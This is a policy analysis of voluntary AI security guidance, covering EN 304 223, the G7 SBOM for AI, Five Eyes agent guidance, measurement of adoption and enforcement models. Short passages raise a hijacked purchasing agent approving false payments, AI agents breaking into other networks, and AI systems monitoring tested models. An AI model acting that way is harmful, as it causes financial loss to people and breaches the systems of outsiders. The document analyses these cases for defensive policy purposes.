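EN 304 223 does not give a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated on 21 October 2026, describes only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* identifies that standard as EN 18286, with legal effect from 14 October. The Estonian catalogue entry for EN 304 223, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025), also lists "None" under related directives or regulations.

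A European standard can become a harmonised standard under the AI Act only if the European Commission has requested it. Once Europe's national standards bodies have approved the draft by vote, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, as its *General FAQ* explains. The Commission sent its request for the AI Act to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. ETSI wrote EN 304 223 outside this process.

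CEN and CENELEC opened their own draft on the subject, prEN 18282, for public comment from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), follows Article 15 much more closely than EN 304 223 does. It sets out how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five kinds of attack and weakness. It also has sections on testing, including acceptance criteria, and an annex that matches its clauses to the Act.

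If the Commission accepts this standard, a provider of high-risk AI will have a strong reason to follow it first and treat EN 304 223 as supplementary. Acceptance could come by December 2027, but the timing is uncertain. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption by CEN and CENELEC to the Official Journal, and the comment period on prEN 18282 ends almost 17 months before December 2027.

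EN 304 223 could still affect the law indirectly. Pandza similarly told an audience that EN 303 645 was not suitable as a harmonised standard under the EU directive on radio equipment but could inform the development of one. A standard can also gain legal status elsewhere when it has none in the system that produced it. The Estonian entry for EN 303 645, ETSI's *CYBER; Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2020), lists no related EU law, but Britain wrote four of the standard's provisions into regulations.

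Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems have no duty under Article 15 until December 2027. The finished European text on the security of AI systems is EN 304 223. A company that follows it now will have records of its threats, datasets and tests when the duty begins, but will then have to check them against whatever the Commission has cited.

### How the SBOM for AI overlaps with EU duties

Annex IV of the AI Act lists what providers of high-risk systems must include in their technical documentation. The G7's minimum elements overlap with part of this list.

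| Subject | G7 SBOM for AI | AI Act, Annex IV |
|---|---|---|
| Origin, labelling and cleaning of training data | Yes | Yes |
| System architecture | Components and data flows | Yes |
| Cyber security measures | Yes | Yes |
| Performance | Security metrics and operational figures | Accuracy and the suitability of the metrics |
| Hash of each model | Yes | Not named |
| Human oversight | No | Yes |
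| Risk management | No | Yes |

Providers prepare the Annex IV file for authorities and the bodies that assess products, whereas an SBOM is mainly for customers and their security teams. Article 13 separately requires providers to give instructions to the organisations that use a system, including information on its accuracy and cyber security.

The overlap is most useful for datasets and architecture, where a provider could reuse much of the information. But nothing in the Act makes a complete SBOM proof of compliance, and a provider would still have to describe its risk management and human oversight. Morgan Lewis thinks EU regulators might follow the G7 elements in future guidance on documentation.

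Governments could give the SBOM for AI more force by asking for it when they buy AI. G7 digital ministers seemed interested in procurement rules when they met in Paris on 29 May 2026, 17 days after the cyber security agencies had published the elements. The ministers' declaration, G7 (2026), recommends AI procurement guidelines that private companies could also refer to. It acknowledges the cyber security group's work in general terms but does not mention the SBOM for AI, so officials could write guidelines that fully follow the declaration without asking suppliers for one.

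### American contracts for AI

The Five Eyes guidance on AI agents could shape American defence procurement. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) explains that the US Defense Department has signalled that it plans to set mandatory security requirements for the AI it buys. Congress told the department to draw these requirements from existing cyber security documents to the "maximum extent feasible". The law firm thinks the guidance may well inform them because it is among the first texts on agents to carry American agencies' names.

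That is plausible, but the drafters have many other documents to draw on, including NIST's. They will also need provisions that a contracting officer can enforce, so they would have to rewrite most of the guidance on agents before using it. The guidance could also inform their work without leaving a visible trace. A clause that repeats a distinctive recommendation, such as denying access to any agent missing from a trusted registry, would be better evidence of its influence.

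A clause proposed for contracts of the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, shows how such rewriting can make guidance specific and enforceable. Contractors that supply AI would have to keep all relevant logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data, or be in breach of contract. The guidance on agents recommends logging but gives no retention period, so a contractor could follow it and still delete its logs after a week.

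Private buyers can do the same without waiting for a government. A hospital that buys an AI triage tool could require the supplier to deliver an SBOM with 20 named elements and to update it within ten days of any change to the model. The supplier would then have to provide those 20 elements to the hospital, although all 50 remain optional under the G7 text. The main limit of this route is that the supplier would owe nothing to other hospitals, so each buyer needs the knowledge and bargaining power to insist on such terms itself.

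### Joint guidance as a standard of care

Lawyers often tell clients that voluntary guidance will matter in court. A person who sues for negligence usually has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Official advice could help a judge or jury decide what was reasonable. Morgan Lewis writes that the G7's SBOM for AI may "meaningfully affect the standard of care", and Crowell & Moring advises companies to build a "defensible record" that they considered the risks in the guidance on agents.

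Neither firm names a case in which a court or regulator relied on joint AI guidance. Both publish these alerts partly to attract clients, who are more likely to call if the guidance sounds important. But older cases on cyber security support a weaker version of their claim.

The most helpful case is *FTC v. Wyndham*. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment card details. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued, alleging unfair security practices, and Wyndham objected that nobody had told it what the law required. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the case go ahead, partly because the FTC had published a guidebook for businesses in 2007 that advised against many of the practices at issue. The guidebook was not binding and did not state that the law required any particular measure, but it helped defeat Wyndham's argument that it had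 no fair warning. The parties later settled, so the courts never decided whether Wyndham's security had been unlawful.

The analogy with joint guidance is imperfect because the FTC both wrote the guidebook and enforced the law, so a company could expect the guidebook to reflect how the law would be enforced. The NCSC and the NSA enforce no general duty of care on AI providers. A claimant could use the 2023 Guidelines to show that a risk was well known by November 2023, which is easier than showing that every careful company would have followed a given recommendation.

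Vague recommendations will be the hardest to use in court. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonably designed" security programme, because the order did not specify clearly enough what the company had to do. The ruling concerned an enforceable order, so it does not stop lawyers from citing vague guidance as evidence of negligence. But a lawyer who accuses a provider of failing to carry out "appropriate and effective" evaluation faces a similar difficulty, and will need an expert witness to explain what such an evaluation would have involved.

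Defendants can also quote the agencies' own disclaimers that the advice is optional, but this is a weak defense when the precaution was cheap. Suppose an attacker uses an unregistered key to take over a company's purchasing agent and approves false payments. The injured supplier can point out that six agencies had recommended blocking such keys and that this simple measure would have stopped the attack. If the attacker had instead used a manager's stolen password, the company's failure to block unregistered keys would be irrelevant, because it would not have caused the loss.

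Legislators can settle some of this uncertainty. A 2018 Ohio law gives businesses a defence against certain data breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conforms to one of several named frameworks, including NIST's and the ISO 27000 series. This gives voluntary guidance legal effect without making it mandatory. A one-off joint document would be a weaker candidate for such a law, because the named frameworks come from bodies that maintain and revise them.

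Insurers can be stricter than courts. In July 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a federal court to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated in its application that it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication, a second check at login. Travelers alleged that only the firewall had this protection. The following month the two sides agreed to treat the policy as void, although no law had required the company to use multi-factor authentication.

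Insurers could ask similar questions about AI, such as whether an applicant's AI agents can write to their own logs. Morgan Lewis lists insurance questionnaires as one way voluntary guidance can become important, but doesn't name an insurer that asks for an SBOM for AI. The International Control Services dispute also suggests a risk in the advice to keep a defensible record. A company that compares itself with the guidance on agents and closes every gap it finds has good evidence of care, but one that leaves gaps open has a dated record of risks it knew about and accepted.

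## Measuring whether anyone follows it

A hospital that writes the agencies' advice into a contract can check whether that supplier follows it, but can't tell from the contract how many other suppliers do, or whether they would have done the same without the advice. The table ranks seven kinds of evidence that could help, from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
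|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Which governments endorse the text | Whether any company has read it |
| Downloads and press | That the text reached some readers | Who they were, or whether they acted on it |
| Citations in other texts | That other drafters used it | Whether anyone follows the citing text |
| Self-reported adoption | What organisations believe they do, or are willing to claim | Whether they do it |
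| Published company policies | A public statement that customers can quote | Whether staff keep to it |
| Independent audit | What the company did when the auditor looked | Why the company did it |
| Fewer or less harmful incidents | Whether security improved | Whether the guidance was the reason |

The table orders the measures by how close they come to what the agencies want, which is fewer successful attacks. The cause is no easier to identify further down the table, and a fall in attacks, the best possible result, would be the hardest to trace to a document.

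### Signatures, readers and citations

The agencies that signed a joint AI document are easy to count because their names are on it, but its readers are harder to count. No agency appears to have published download figures for any of these documents. In such figures, a download by a curious student would also count the same as one by the engineer who secures a bank's AI system.

British evidence suggests that few businesses think of official bodies as a source of advice. Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 for DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). Only 1 per cent named the NCSC as a place they had looked for information or guidance on cyber security. When interviewers read out the names of government campaigns, guides and codes, 58 per cent recognised at least one, up from 38 per cent a year earlier.

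Part of that rise may have come from DSIT adding two new codes to the list, which gave people more chances to say yes. One of them, the Software Security Code of Practice, was only a few months old, yet 22 per cent of businesses said they had heard of it, compared with 17 per cent for Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that the government launched in 2014. Some respondents probably said yes to a name that sounded familiar, and DSIT could find out how many by adding an invented code to the list. DSIT did not ask about the British AI code or any of the joint AI documents.

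A citation is better evidence, because someone had to find the text and decide it was useful. ETSI's standard shares passages with the 2023 Guidelines, which shows that it drew on them, at least indirectly. But a single ministry can produce several citations by itself, as DSIT did with its code and implementation guide. A fair count would exclude documents by the signatories' own governments and give a copied requirement more weight than a link.

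### What businesses say about their AI security

Nobody appears to have published a survey of organisations that names the 2023 Guidelines or the later joint documents. The British government has asked about AI security more generally, and its first survey was early enough to serve as a rough baseline. For DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), interviewers telephoned businesses in January and February 2024, two to three months after the Guidelines appeared. IFF Research (2025), which conducted the survey, reports that 47 per cent of businesses using AI had no specific arrangements for AI-related risks, and that 14 per cent had not considered cyber security for AI at all.

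By late 2025, 31 per cent of British businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it, according to the breaches survey. Of these, 24 per cent had security practices to manage the risks, 38 per cent planned to introduce some within a year, and 31 per cent had no plans to.

A careless reader could subtract 47 from 100 and conclude that the share of businesses with AI security practices had fallen from 53 to 24 per cent. The two figures are not comparable, because the later one includes businesses that had not yet adopted AI and had little to secure. Only 21 per cent of all businesses had already adopted AI tools. If every business with security practices belonged to that group, the share among actual users would be

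0.24 × 31 / 21 = 35 per cent,

and the true figure is probably lower. Roughly two-thirds of British businesses that use AI therefore have no security practices for it, two years after the 2023 Guidelines and most of a year after the British code.

DSIT also asked businesses that recognised any of the government schemes what they had done as a result. Thirty-eight per cent said they had made at least one change to their security, and 46 per cent had done nothing. Since 58 per cent of businesses recognised a scheme, this means that about

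0.58 × 0.38 = 22 per cent

of all businesses say government guidance led them to change something. That is a respectable figure if they remember correctly, but it covers years of publicity for several schemes. A single joint document on AI is unlikely to have come close.

The same survey shows that some businesses follow advice they have never heard of. Cyber Essentials requires controls in five areas, such as firewalls and software updates. Twenty-four per cent of businesses reported controls in all five, but only 17 per cent had heard of the scheme and 5 per cent said they adhered to it. So at least 7 per cent of businesses reported all the controls without having heard of the scheme. They may have learned of the controls from an IT supplier who knew the scheme, or adopted them independently.

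Self-reports also depend on what the respondent knows. Ipsos spoke to the person most responsible for cyber security in each business, and 18 per cent of them did not know whether their business adhered to Cyber Essentials or to ISO 27001.

### Companies that sell AI security

Awareness is much higher among specialists. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) includes a survey of 50 companies that sell AI security services, out of 127 contacted. Ninety-two per cent knew of the British AI code and 86 per cent knew of EN 304 223. Before the interviewer had mentioned either document, about half said they referred to them when creating or selling their services. Only eight companies (16 per cent) used the code in their dealings with clients, and seven (14 per cent) used the standard.

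The 86 per cent figure may be unreliable. Interviews began on 26 November 2025, before ETSI published the European Standard on 8 December. Some respondents may have been thinking of the technical specification from April, which has the same provisions, and others may not have wanted to admit they didn't know a standard in their own field. These companies also profit when clients worry about AI security, so their enthusiasm is a poor guide to what retailers or model developers do.

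Respondents' explanations are more useful than the percentages. On a scale of 1 to 10, those who knew of the documents expected them to have an influence of 6.1 on average, and the most common answer was 5. Many of those who gave high scores said the documents reinforced what they already did. DSIT, a government department with good reason to hope otherwise, concludes that for these companies the codes confirm current practice more than they change it. Downs and colleagues' selection objection would predict this result.

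### The Secure by Design pledge

Companies mostly promised nothing when governments issued the 2023 Guidelines. CISA tried a different approach with ordinary business software. A year after it published the joint guide on "secure by design" software, it invited manufacturers to sign a pledge based on the same ideas. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* has seven goals:

- more use of multi-factor authentication
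- fewer default passwords
- fewer flaws of at least one common type
- wider installation of security updates
- a policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws
- fuller public records of flaws
- better evidence for customers who need to investigate an intrusion.

Signatories promise a good-faith effort for one year and should publish any measurable progress. A company that makes no measurable progress is encouraged to explain why to CISA, and can do so privately. CISA "does not enforce nor verify adherence".

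The pledge had 68 signatories at its launch on 8 May 2024 and 267 by September 2025, according to CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers*. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a blog post from a security company, puts the total at 367 in July 2026. CISA treated signing the pledge as equivalent to following it when it called the early growth "a significant shift toward making secure design a standard practice".

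Progress reports are better evidence, but there are far fewer of them. Jack Cable, who helped lead the project at CISA, said after about six months that perhaps 15 reports showed concrete progress. The pledge had 248 signatories by then, according to The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, though none had reached its deadline. Companies that spoke to The Record for *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* said they had made significant improvements since signing.

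In June 2025, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed ten companies, including Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Microsoft. It would be unfair to divide ten by 267, because most signatories still had time left. The original 68 did not. Even if all ten belonged to that group, only

10 / 68 = 15 per cent

of the companies whose year was up appeared on the page.

The other 85 per cent may still have acted, and may even have published something. Cable had praised Google's work on secure coding months earlier, but Google was also missing from the page. The gaps matter because the page was supposed to provide the accountability. Cable told The Record that CISA would not remove companies that failed to report, since customers could see who had published nothing. Customers can see this only if the list is complete. He also said CISA wanted a civil society organisation to judge progress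 independently, but no such review appears to have come out.

The reports vary widely because companies choose their own measures. One company can publish the share of its customers who use multi-factor authentication, while another can write a blog post about a single product. Bright Defense mentions an unusually frank example from July 2025, in which the security company Sophos said it had made progress on all seven goals but had not fully met every one.

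### Scoring what companies publish

Researchers can score companies' public documents against a fixed list instead of relying on the companies' own summaries. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* for 16 companies that had made eight promises to the US government in 2023 or 2024. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately marked all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

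The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple, which had signed a year later than most, came last with 13 per cent.

The promise closest to the 2023 Guidelines concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights of a model can run it without the developer's permission or safeguards. Wang and colleagues looked for three things: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored two out of three, Amazon and Google scored one, and the other 11 companies scored none. The average is therefore

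(2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1) / (16 × 3) = 8 / 48 = 17 per cent.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have a good reason to keep some of these details from attackers. Some of the 11 also hardly develop models, so they may have few weights to protect. But at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without much risk. Eight companies also scored zero on another promise, to reward outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy is a weak excuse there too, because a reward that nobody knows about attracts no reports.

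Some high scores mean just as little. Companies averaged 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no audio or image models received full marks.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that followed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the promises better. They did not score the companies' conduct before signing, so their results cannot show whether any company improved. They recommend that six months after making a promise, companies report what they have done, and that governments say from the start what evidence would be enough.

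The OECD has set up something similar for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which also covers security. Companies answer a common questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers. A shared format makes companies easier to compare, but the answers are still self-reports.

Outsiders can check some practices without asking anyone. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) examines whether the 40 companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index, give people a way to report security flaws. The 2023 Guidelines recommend that AI providers do this.

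| DAX companies with | 2023 | Later check |
|---|---|---|
| A contact file for reporting flaws (security.txt) | 10 (25%) | 35 (87.5%) |
| A disclosure programme | 19 (47.5%) | 29 (72.5%) |
| At least one of these | 20 (50%) | 37 (92.5%) |

This is a large and well-measured change in practice. The easiest step, publishing a contact file, spread the most. It requires only a short text file on a website, whereas a disclosure programme needs people to deal with the reports. But new EU cyber security rules were arriving during the same period, and the study has no comparison group outside the EU, so it cannot show that voluntary guidance caused the increase. Similar work on AI companies would be very useful.

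### Supply and demand for SBOMs for AI

Adoption of software bills of materials should be easier to measure than adoption of most recommendations because, as Friedman and Leiserson point out, it is fairly simple to tell whether one exists and is well formed. But nobody seems to have counted how many AI suppliers produce one. So the best account of the market is Friedman and Leiserson's June 2026 policy memo, which relies on argument and examples rather than a survey.

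On the supply side, Friedman and Leiserson find several companies that sell tools for creating AI SBOMs and at least two open-source projects. They also know of more than one major contractor that says it already keeps such records internally, possibly because it expects governments to ask for them. But many developers of the largest commercial models treat their training data as a trade secret, so the fields for data sources will often be empty for the models most people use. Friedman and Leiserson would keep those fields and have suppliers state that the information is missing.

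The memo describes demand for a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI as immature. Customers struggle to ask for one while nobody agrees on its contents, and toolmakers don't know what to build until customers ask. The memo proposes starting with a looser contract term that would require a supplier to keep an inventory of its models, datasets and software, and use it to answer questions when a new risk appears. A requirement to hand over a full SBOM would come later, once a working group had agreed on its minimum contents.

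That sequence makes sense for the market, but it makes uptake hard to measure. Outsiders can't see an internal inventory, so uptake could grow for years with little public evidence. Buyers could provide that evidence by publishing how many suppliers they asked for an inventory and how many could answer a test question, such as which of their products use a particular dataset.

### Audits and who pays for them

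An auditor can check whether a company follows its published policy, but no independent audit of compliance with the joint AI documents appears to exist. EN 304 223 is the most likely basis for one once ETSI has finished its method for assessing systems.

Uptake of Cyber Essentials gives an idea of how many organisations would volunteer for certification. Cyber Essentials Plus requires an external technical assessment, which the basic certificate does not. In the breaches survey, 5 per cent of businesses said they held the basic certificate and 2 per cent said they held Plus, compared with 35 and 12 per cent of large businesses.

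Outside pressure seems to matter more than organisations' curiosity about their own security. One charity told interviewers that it had never found Cyber Essentials very useful but was considering the Plus version because insurers had begun to ask for it. Twenty-six per cent of large businesses now require their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, up from 10 per cent a year earlier, although DSIT interviewed only 155 large businesses.

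Audits also have a weakness, because the company being audited usually pays for them. *sec-certs* (2023) studies certificates issued under Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of IT products, and argues that this arrangement gives laboratories an incentive to pass products that should fail. Much of the evidence is also confidential, so outsiders cannot check the laboratory's work. An audit of AI providers would be more convincing if customers or a regulator chose the auditor and the findings were public.

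### Counting incidents

Raw incident counts can easily mislead, although a fall in incidents would be the most welcome evidence. In the British survey, 69 per cent of large businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42 per cent of those with fewer than ten employees, even though 90 per cent of the large businesses required two-factor authentication and only 43 per cent of the smallest did. Large companies are more attractive targets, and they are probably also better at noticing attacks. A company that follows the agencies' advice on logging may have a worse record afterwards because it discovers intrusions it would previously have missed.

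CISA expects the same problem with its pledge. It says a manufacturer working to remove a type of flaw may report more flaws for a while, and that this increase should count as success if the number falls in the long run.

Growth in the use of AI distorts the count too. Suppose 1,000 AI systems suffer 50 incidents one year, and 3,000 systems suffer 90 incidents two years later. The count has risen by 80 per cent, but the rate has fallen from 5 to 3 per cent. Attackers are also improving, so even a steady rate could mean defences have got better.

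Harm is no easier to measure. The median cost of a British business's most disruptive breach was £0, and only the worst 5 per cent of cases cost £4,000 or more. The agencies most want to prevent disasters, but these are so rare that a survey of 2,000 businesses will include hardly any.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined AI in both attack and defence in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). Its summary gives no figures on how many organisations use joint guidance, but its 16 options for policymakers include harmonising requirements and better application of fundamental security practices. In one of its examples, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices whose owners had ignored advice, much older than any AI guidance, to use strong passwords and multi-factor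 authentication.

A single case that identifies the missing precaution can be more informative than a national total. If investigators routinely recorded which recommendations a victim had followed, researchers could compare victims with similar organisations that avoided harm.

### How much credit signing deserves

Suppose researchers solve all these problems and can reliably measure one practice, such as testing AI agents before use. They survey firms before a joint document appears and again three years later.

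| Firms in | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatory countries | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| Other countries | 20% | 32% | +12 points |

An agency might announce that its document had raised the practice by 15 points. But the practice rose by 12 points in countries that never signed, presumably because of customer demand, news of attacks or better tools. On this evidence, at most

(35 − 20) − (32 − 20) = 3

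of the 15 points can be credited to signing. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed equally if nobody had signed, and that signing in one group had no effect on the other.

Neither assumption is safe. Governments that sign may already have active security agencies and worried companies. The practice would then have grown faster in those countries anyway, and even 3 points would overstate the effect.

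The second assumption fails because firms operate across borders. A cloud company based in the United States may change its testing after reading the guidance and then apply the same rules in Brazil and Indonesia. Its Brazilian subsidiary counts in the "other" group, although the guidance caused the change. If 5 of the 12 points arose this way, the background rise was only 7 points, and the guidance accounts for 8 points in the signatory countries instead of 3. A Brazilian firm can also read the guidance online even if its government didn't sign it, so a small gap between the groups could mean that the guidance failed or that it worked everywhere.

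Chance is a further problem. With n firms in each group in each round, the margin of error on the 3 points, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, is about

1.96 × √[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.32 × 0.68) / n].

With 500 firms in each group in each round, the margin of error is 7.7 points, so the researchers could not distinguish a 3-point effect from no effect. They would need about 3,300 firms in each group in each round, or more than 13,000 interviews in total, to reduce the margin to 3 points.

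### A study that could be done

It would be cheaper and more convincing to compare practices within the same firms. Researchers could take 200 AI providers and use archived copies of their websites to record, for every three months since November 2022, which of three kinds of information each one published:

- information that the 2023 Guidelines recommend and earlier guidance rarely mentioned, such as the ways in which a model may fail
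- security information that older documents already recommended, such as how to report a flaw
- information that customers want but no agency recommended, such as a record of service interruptions.

If the Guidelines mattered, the first kind should have spread faster after November 2023, while the third continued to spread at the same pace as before. A firm's location would matter much less, because each firm would be compared with itself. The researchers should report separately on the companies that helped draft the text, since those companies may have contributed recommendations they already followed. They should also publish their scoring rules in advance and have two people score each page, because Wang and colleagues' scorers often disagreed.

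This design would miss everything firms don't make public, including most access controls and testing. Changes caused by another event of late 2023, such as the political agreement on the EU's AI Act that December, could also look like effects of the Guidelines. If a firm cited the Guidelines when it changed its documentation, that would help rule out other causes.

The agencies could measure the effect of the next joint document more reliably with an experiment. They could pick 1,000 AI providers, send a randomly chosen half of them the text with a short checklist and an offer of help, and compare the two halves a year later. Random selection would keep differences between countries and firms from biasing the comparison. The experiment would measure the effect of sending the document rather than of signing it, but the effect of sending it is probably more useful for a lead agency to know.

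## Enforcing and updating an agreement that has no sanctions

If an experiment showed that most providers ignore the agencies' advice, the agencies could do nothing about it. The joint documents create no body to monitor providers and no duty to report anything. A company that ignores the documents faces no penalty, and a hospital that suspects its supplier of ignoring them has nowhere to complain. Domestic law fills a few of these gaps. In 2025, for example, California required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

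Some agencies have good reason not to want powers of punishment, since a company that expected a fine would hesitate to contact them. Martin (2026) reports in *Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* that ASD sent more than 4,400 warnings of possible attacks in the year to June 2026, and that its tip-offs helped victims find over 360 incidents. ASD wants organisations to report back, so it assures them in its annual threat report that it "is not a regulator" and will not share what they say without their consent.

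ASD can still point to penalties that others impose. Its *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), a summary of the agency heads' warning that June, lists "regulatory penalties" among the possible consequences of faster attacks.

### What can stand in for a penalty

The signatories could use peer review, in which members of a group inspect one another, starting with the AI systems their own governments buy and run. Two agencies could check a third country's government systems against the 2023 Guidelines and publish the results, without needing any new power over companies. No signatory appears to have tried such a review.

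For developers, the nearest equivalent is an outside evaluator. In October 2026, three US agencies advised developers to work with independent external auditors (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they do not use established incident response firms. The two kinds of reviewer have different knowledge. METR's president could tell Congress that developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch the models they were testing, while an incident response firm would know more about how break-ins unfold. A review team could include both, and its findings would be more convincing if the developer had not chosen its members.

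Publicly naming providers that fall short needs no legal power either, but the publisher needs a clear test and a complete list. CISA's page of progress reports on its software pledge was missing companies that may well have made progress. With AI security, attackers would read the list too. An agency could safely name providers that offer no contact for reporting flaws, since anyone can already see that, but it could not disclose a provider's weak access controls until the provider had fixed them.

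Buyers can punish a provider by leaving, and the condition that Downs and colleagues set out for cheating shows how many would have to go. Suppose, to invent an example, that skipping a precaution saves a provider £300,000 once, and that each customer who leaves in protest takes away £50,000 of profit a year for three years. With the same discount factor of 0.95, one departure costs the provider

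£50,000 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) ≈ £135,000.

Two departures cost about £271,000, which is still less than the saving, so the provider has to expect at least three.

Customers will apply this pressure only if the missing precaution puts them at risk. They have much less reason to leave a developer whose AI agents break into somebody else's network. Regulators and courts are more likely than customers to act on harm to outsiders, provided the conduct also breaks a law. Governments can sometimes give direct orders too. Reuters reported that in June 2026 Anthropic had to disable a version of its Mythos model after the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign access.

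### Banking rules that spread without a treaty

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, has no legal authority. In 1988 its members, then from twelve countries, agreed that internationally active banks should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. An ordinary company loan of £100 million counted in full and so required £8 million of capital, while the same amount in home mortgages counted for half and required £4 million.

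More than 100 countries eventually adopted the Basel accord, including nearly all those with internationally active banks. None of the newcomers had a duty to do so, but the process was not entirely voluntary. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common capital rule, which raised the prospect that foreign banks would have to meet it to do business in New York and London. The Basel Committee published its own proposal that December.

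In *Governing Finance* (2008), the political scientist Andrew Walter studied Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. He found a good deal of "mock compliance", his term for when governments adopt international standards on paper while supervisors and companies carry on much as before.

The Committee began to review its members' rules systematically in 2012 and publishes the grades. In December 2014 it rated the European Union "materially non-compliant" with the newer accord, Basel III. The reviewers objected, among other things, to a lower capital charge on loans to small businesses. The EU kept the lower charge and later extended it. The Committee agreed the last parts of Basel III in December 2017, to take effect in 2022, but American regulators did not propose their version until July 2023. Both cases fit Verdier's argument that networks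 of regulators struggle when an agreement hurts important domestic interests.

Like the 1988 Basel accord, the joint AI documents have no legal force and were written by a small group that hoped others would copy them. But a bank supervisor that adopts a Basel rule can impose it on every bank it licenses, whereas AI providers need no licence from the NCSC or CISA. AI guidance could therefore spread to 100 countries, as Basel did, and still lack the enforcement by supervisors that made the banking rules effective.

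### Money laundering and the cost of being listed

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, issues 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. They are not binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them. Reviewers from other members assess each country's laws and, separately, whether those laws work in practice, and the FATF publishes the results. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan, and calls for stronger measures against the few on its "black list".

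The FATF relies on banks and investors to punish listed countries and does not fine anyone itself. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that international banks moved resources away from listed countries, and that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimates that capital flowing into a country falls by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP after it is put on the grey list. Some of that fall may come from the problems that led to the listing, because statistical controls cannot fully remove their effect.

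The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still applied them poorly.

Joint AI guidance is non-binding, like the FATF's recommendations, but it lacks the enforcement process that gives those recommendations force. It would need a published test method, reviewers, and someone with money at stake who reads the results. ETSI's planned method for assessing systems against EN 304 223 could serve as the test method, and insurers or large customers could read the results. Nobody could review thousands of providers this way, but there are few enough developers of the most capable models to review each one every two years, which would be much less work than the FATF's reviews.

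### Norms that every government has affirmed

In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that a state should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure. On 23 December that year, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution calling on all members to be guided by the group's report.

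On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had been preparing for months, so the resolution could hardly have stopped them, but a second attack on the Ukrainian grid followed a year later. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. UN members, including Russia, affirmed the eleven norms again in 2021.

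Critics do use these norms. After an attack disrupted a satellite network at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union blamed Russia and said that such behaviour went against expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set. This is clearly the kind of criticism described in the fourth test of a norm. Russia could not reply that the expectation was a Western invention, although the criticism did not prevent later attacks.

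No critic can use the 2023 Guidelines against a developer in quite this way, because most developers never affirmed them.

| | Basel accords | FATF | UN cyber norms | Joint AI guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed the text | Central banks and supervisors | Governments | Governments | Security agencies |
| Who has to act | Banks, through their supervisors | Governments | Governments | Mostly companies that did not sign |
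| Peer review | Since 2012 | Yes | No | No |
| Public naming | Grades for members | Grey and black lists | Accusations by other governments | None based on the texts |
| Who can impose a cost | Bank supervisors | Banks and investors | Other governments | Customers, and courts under other laws |
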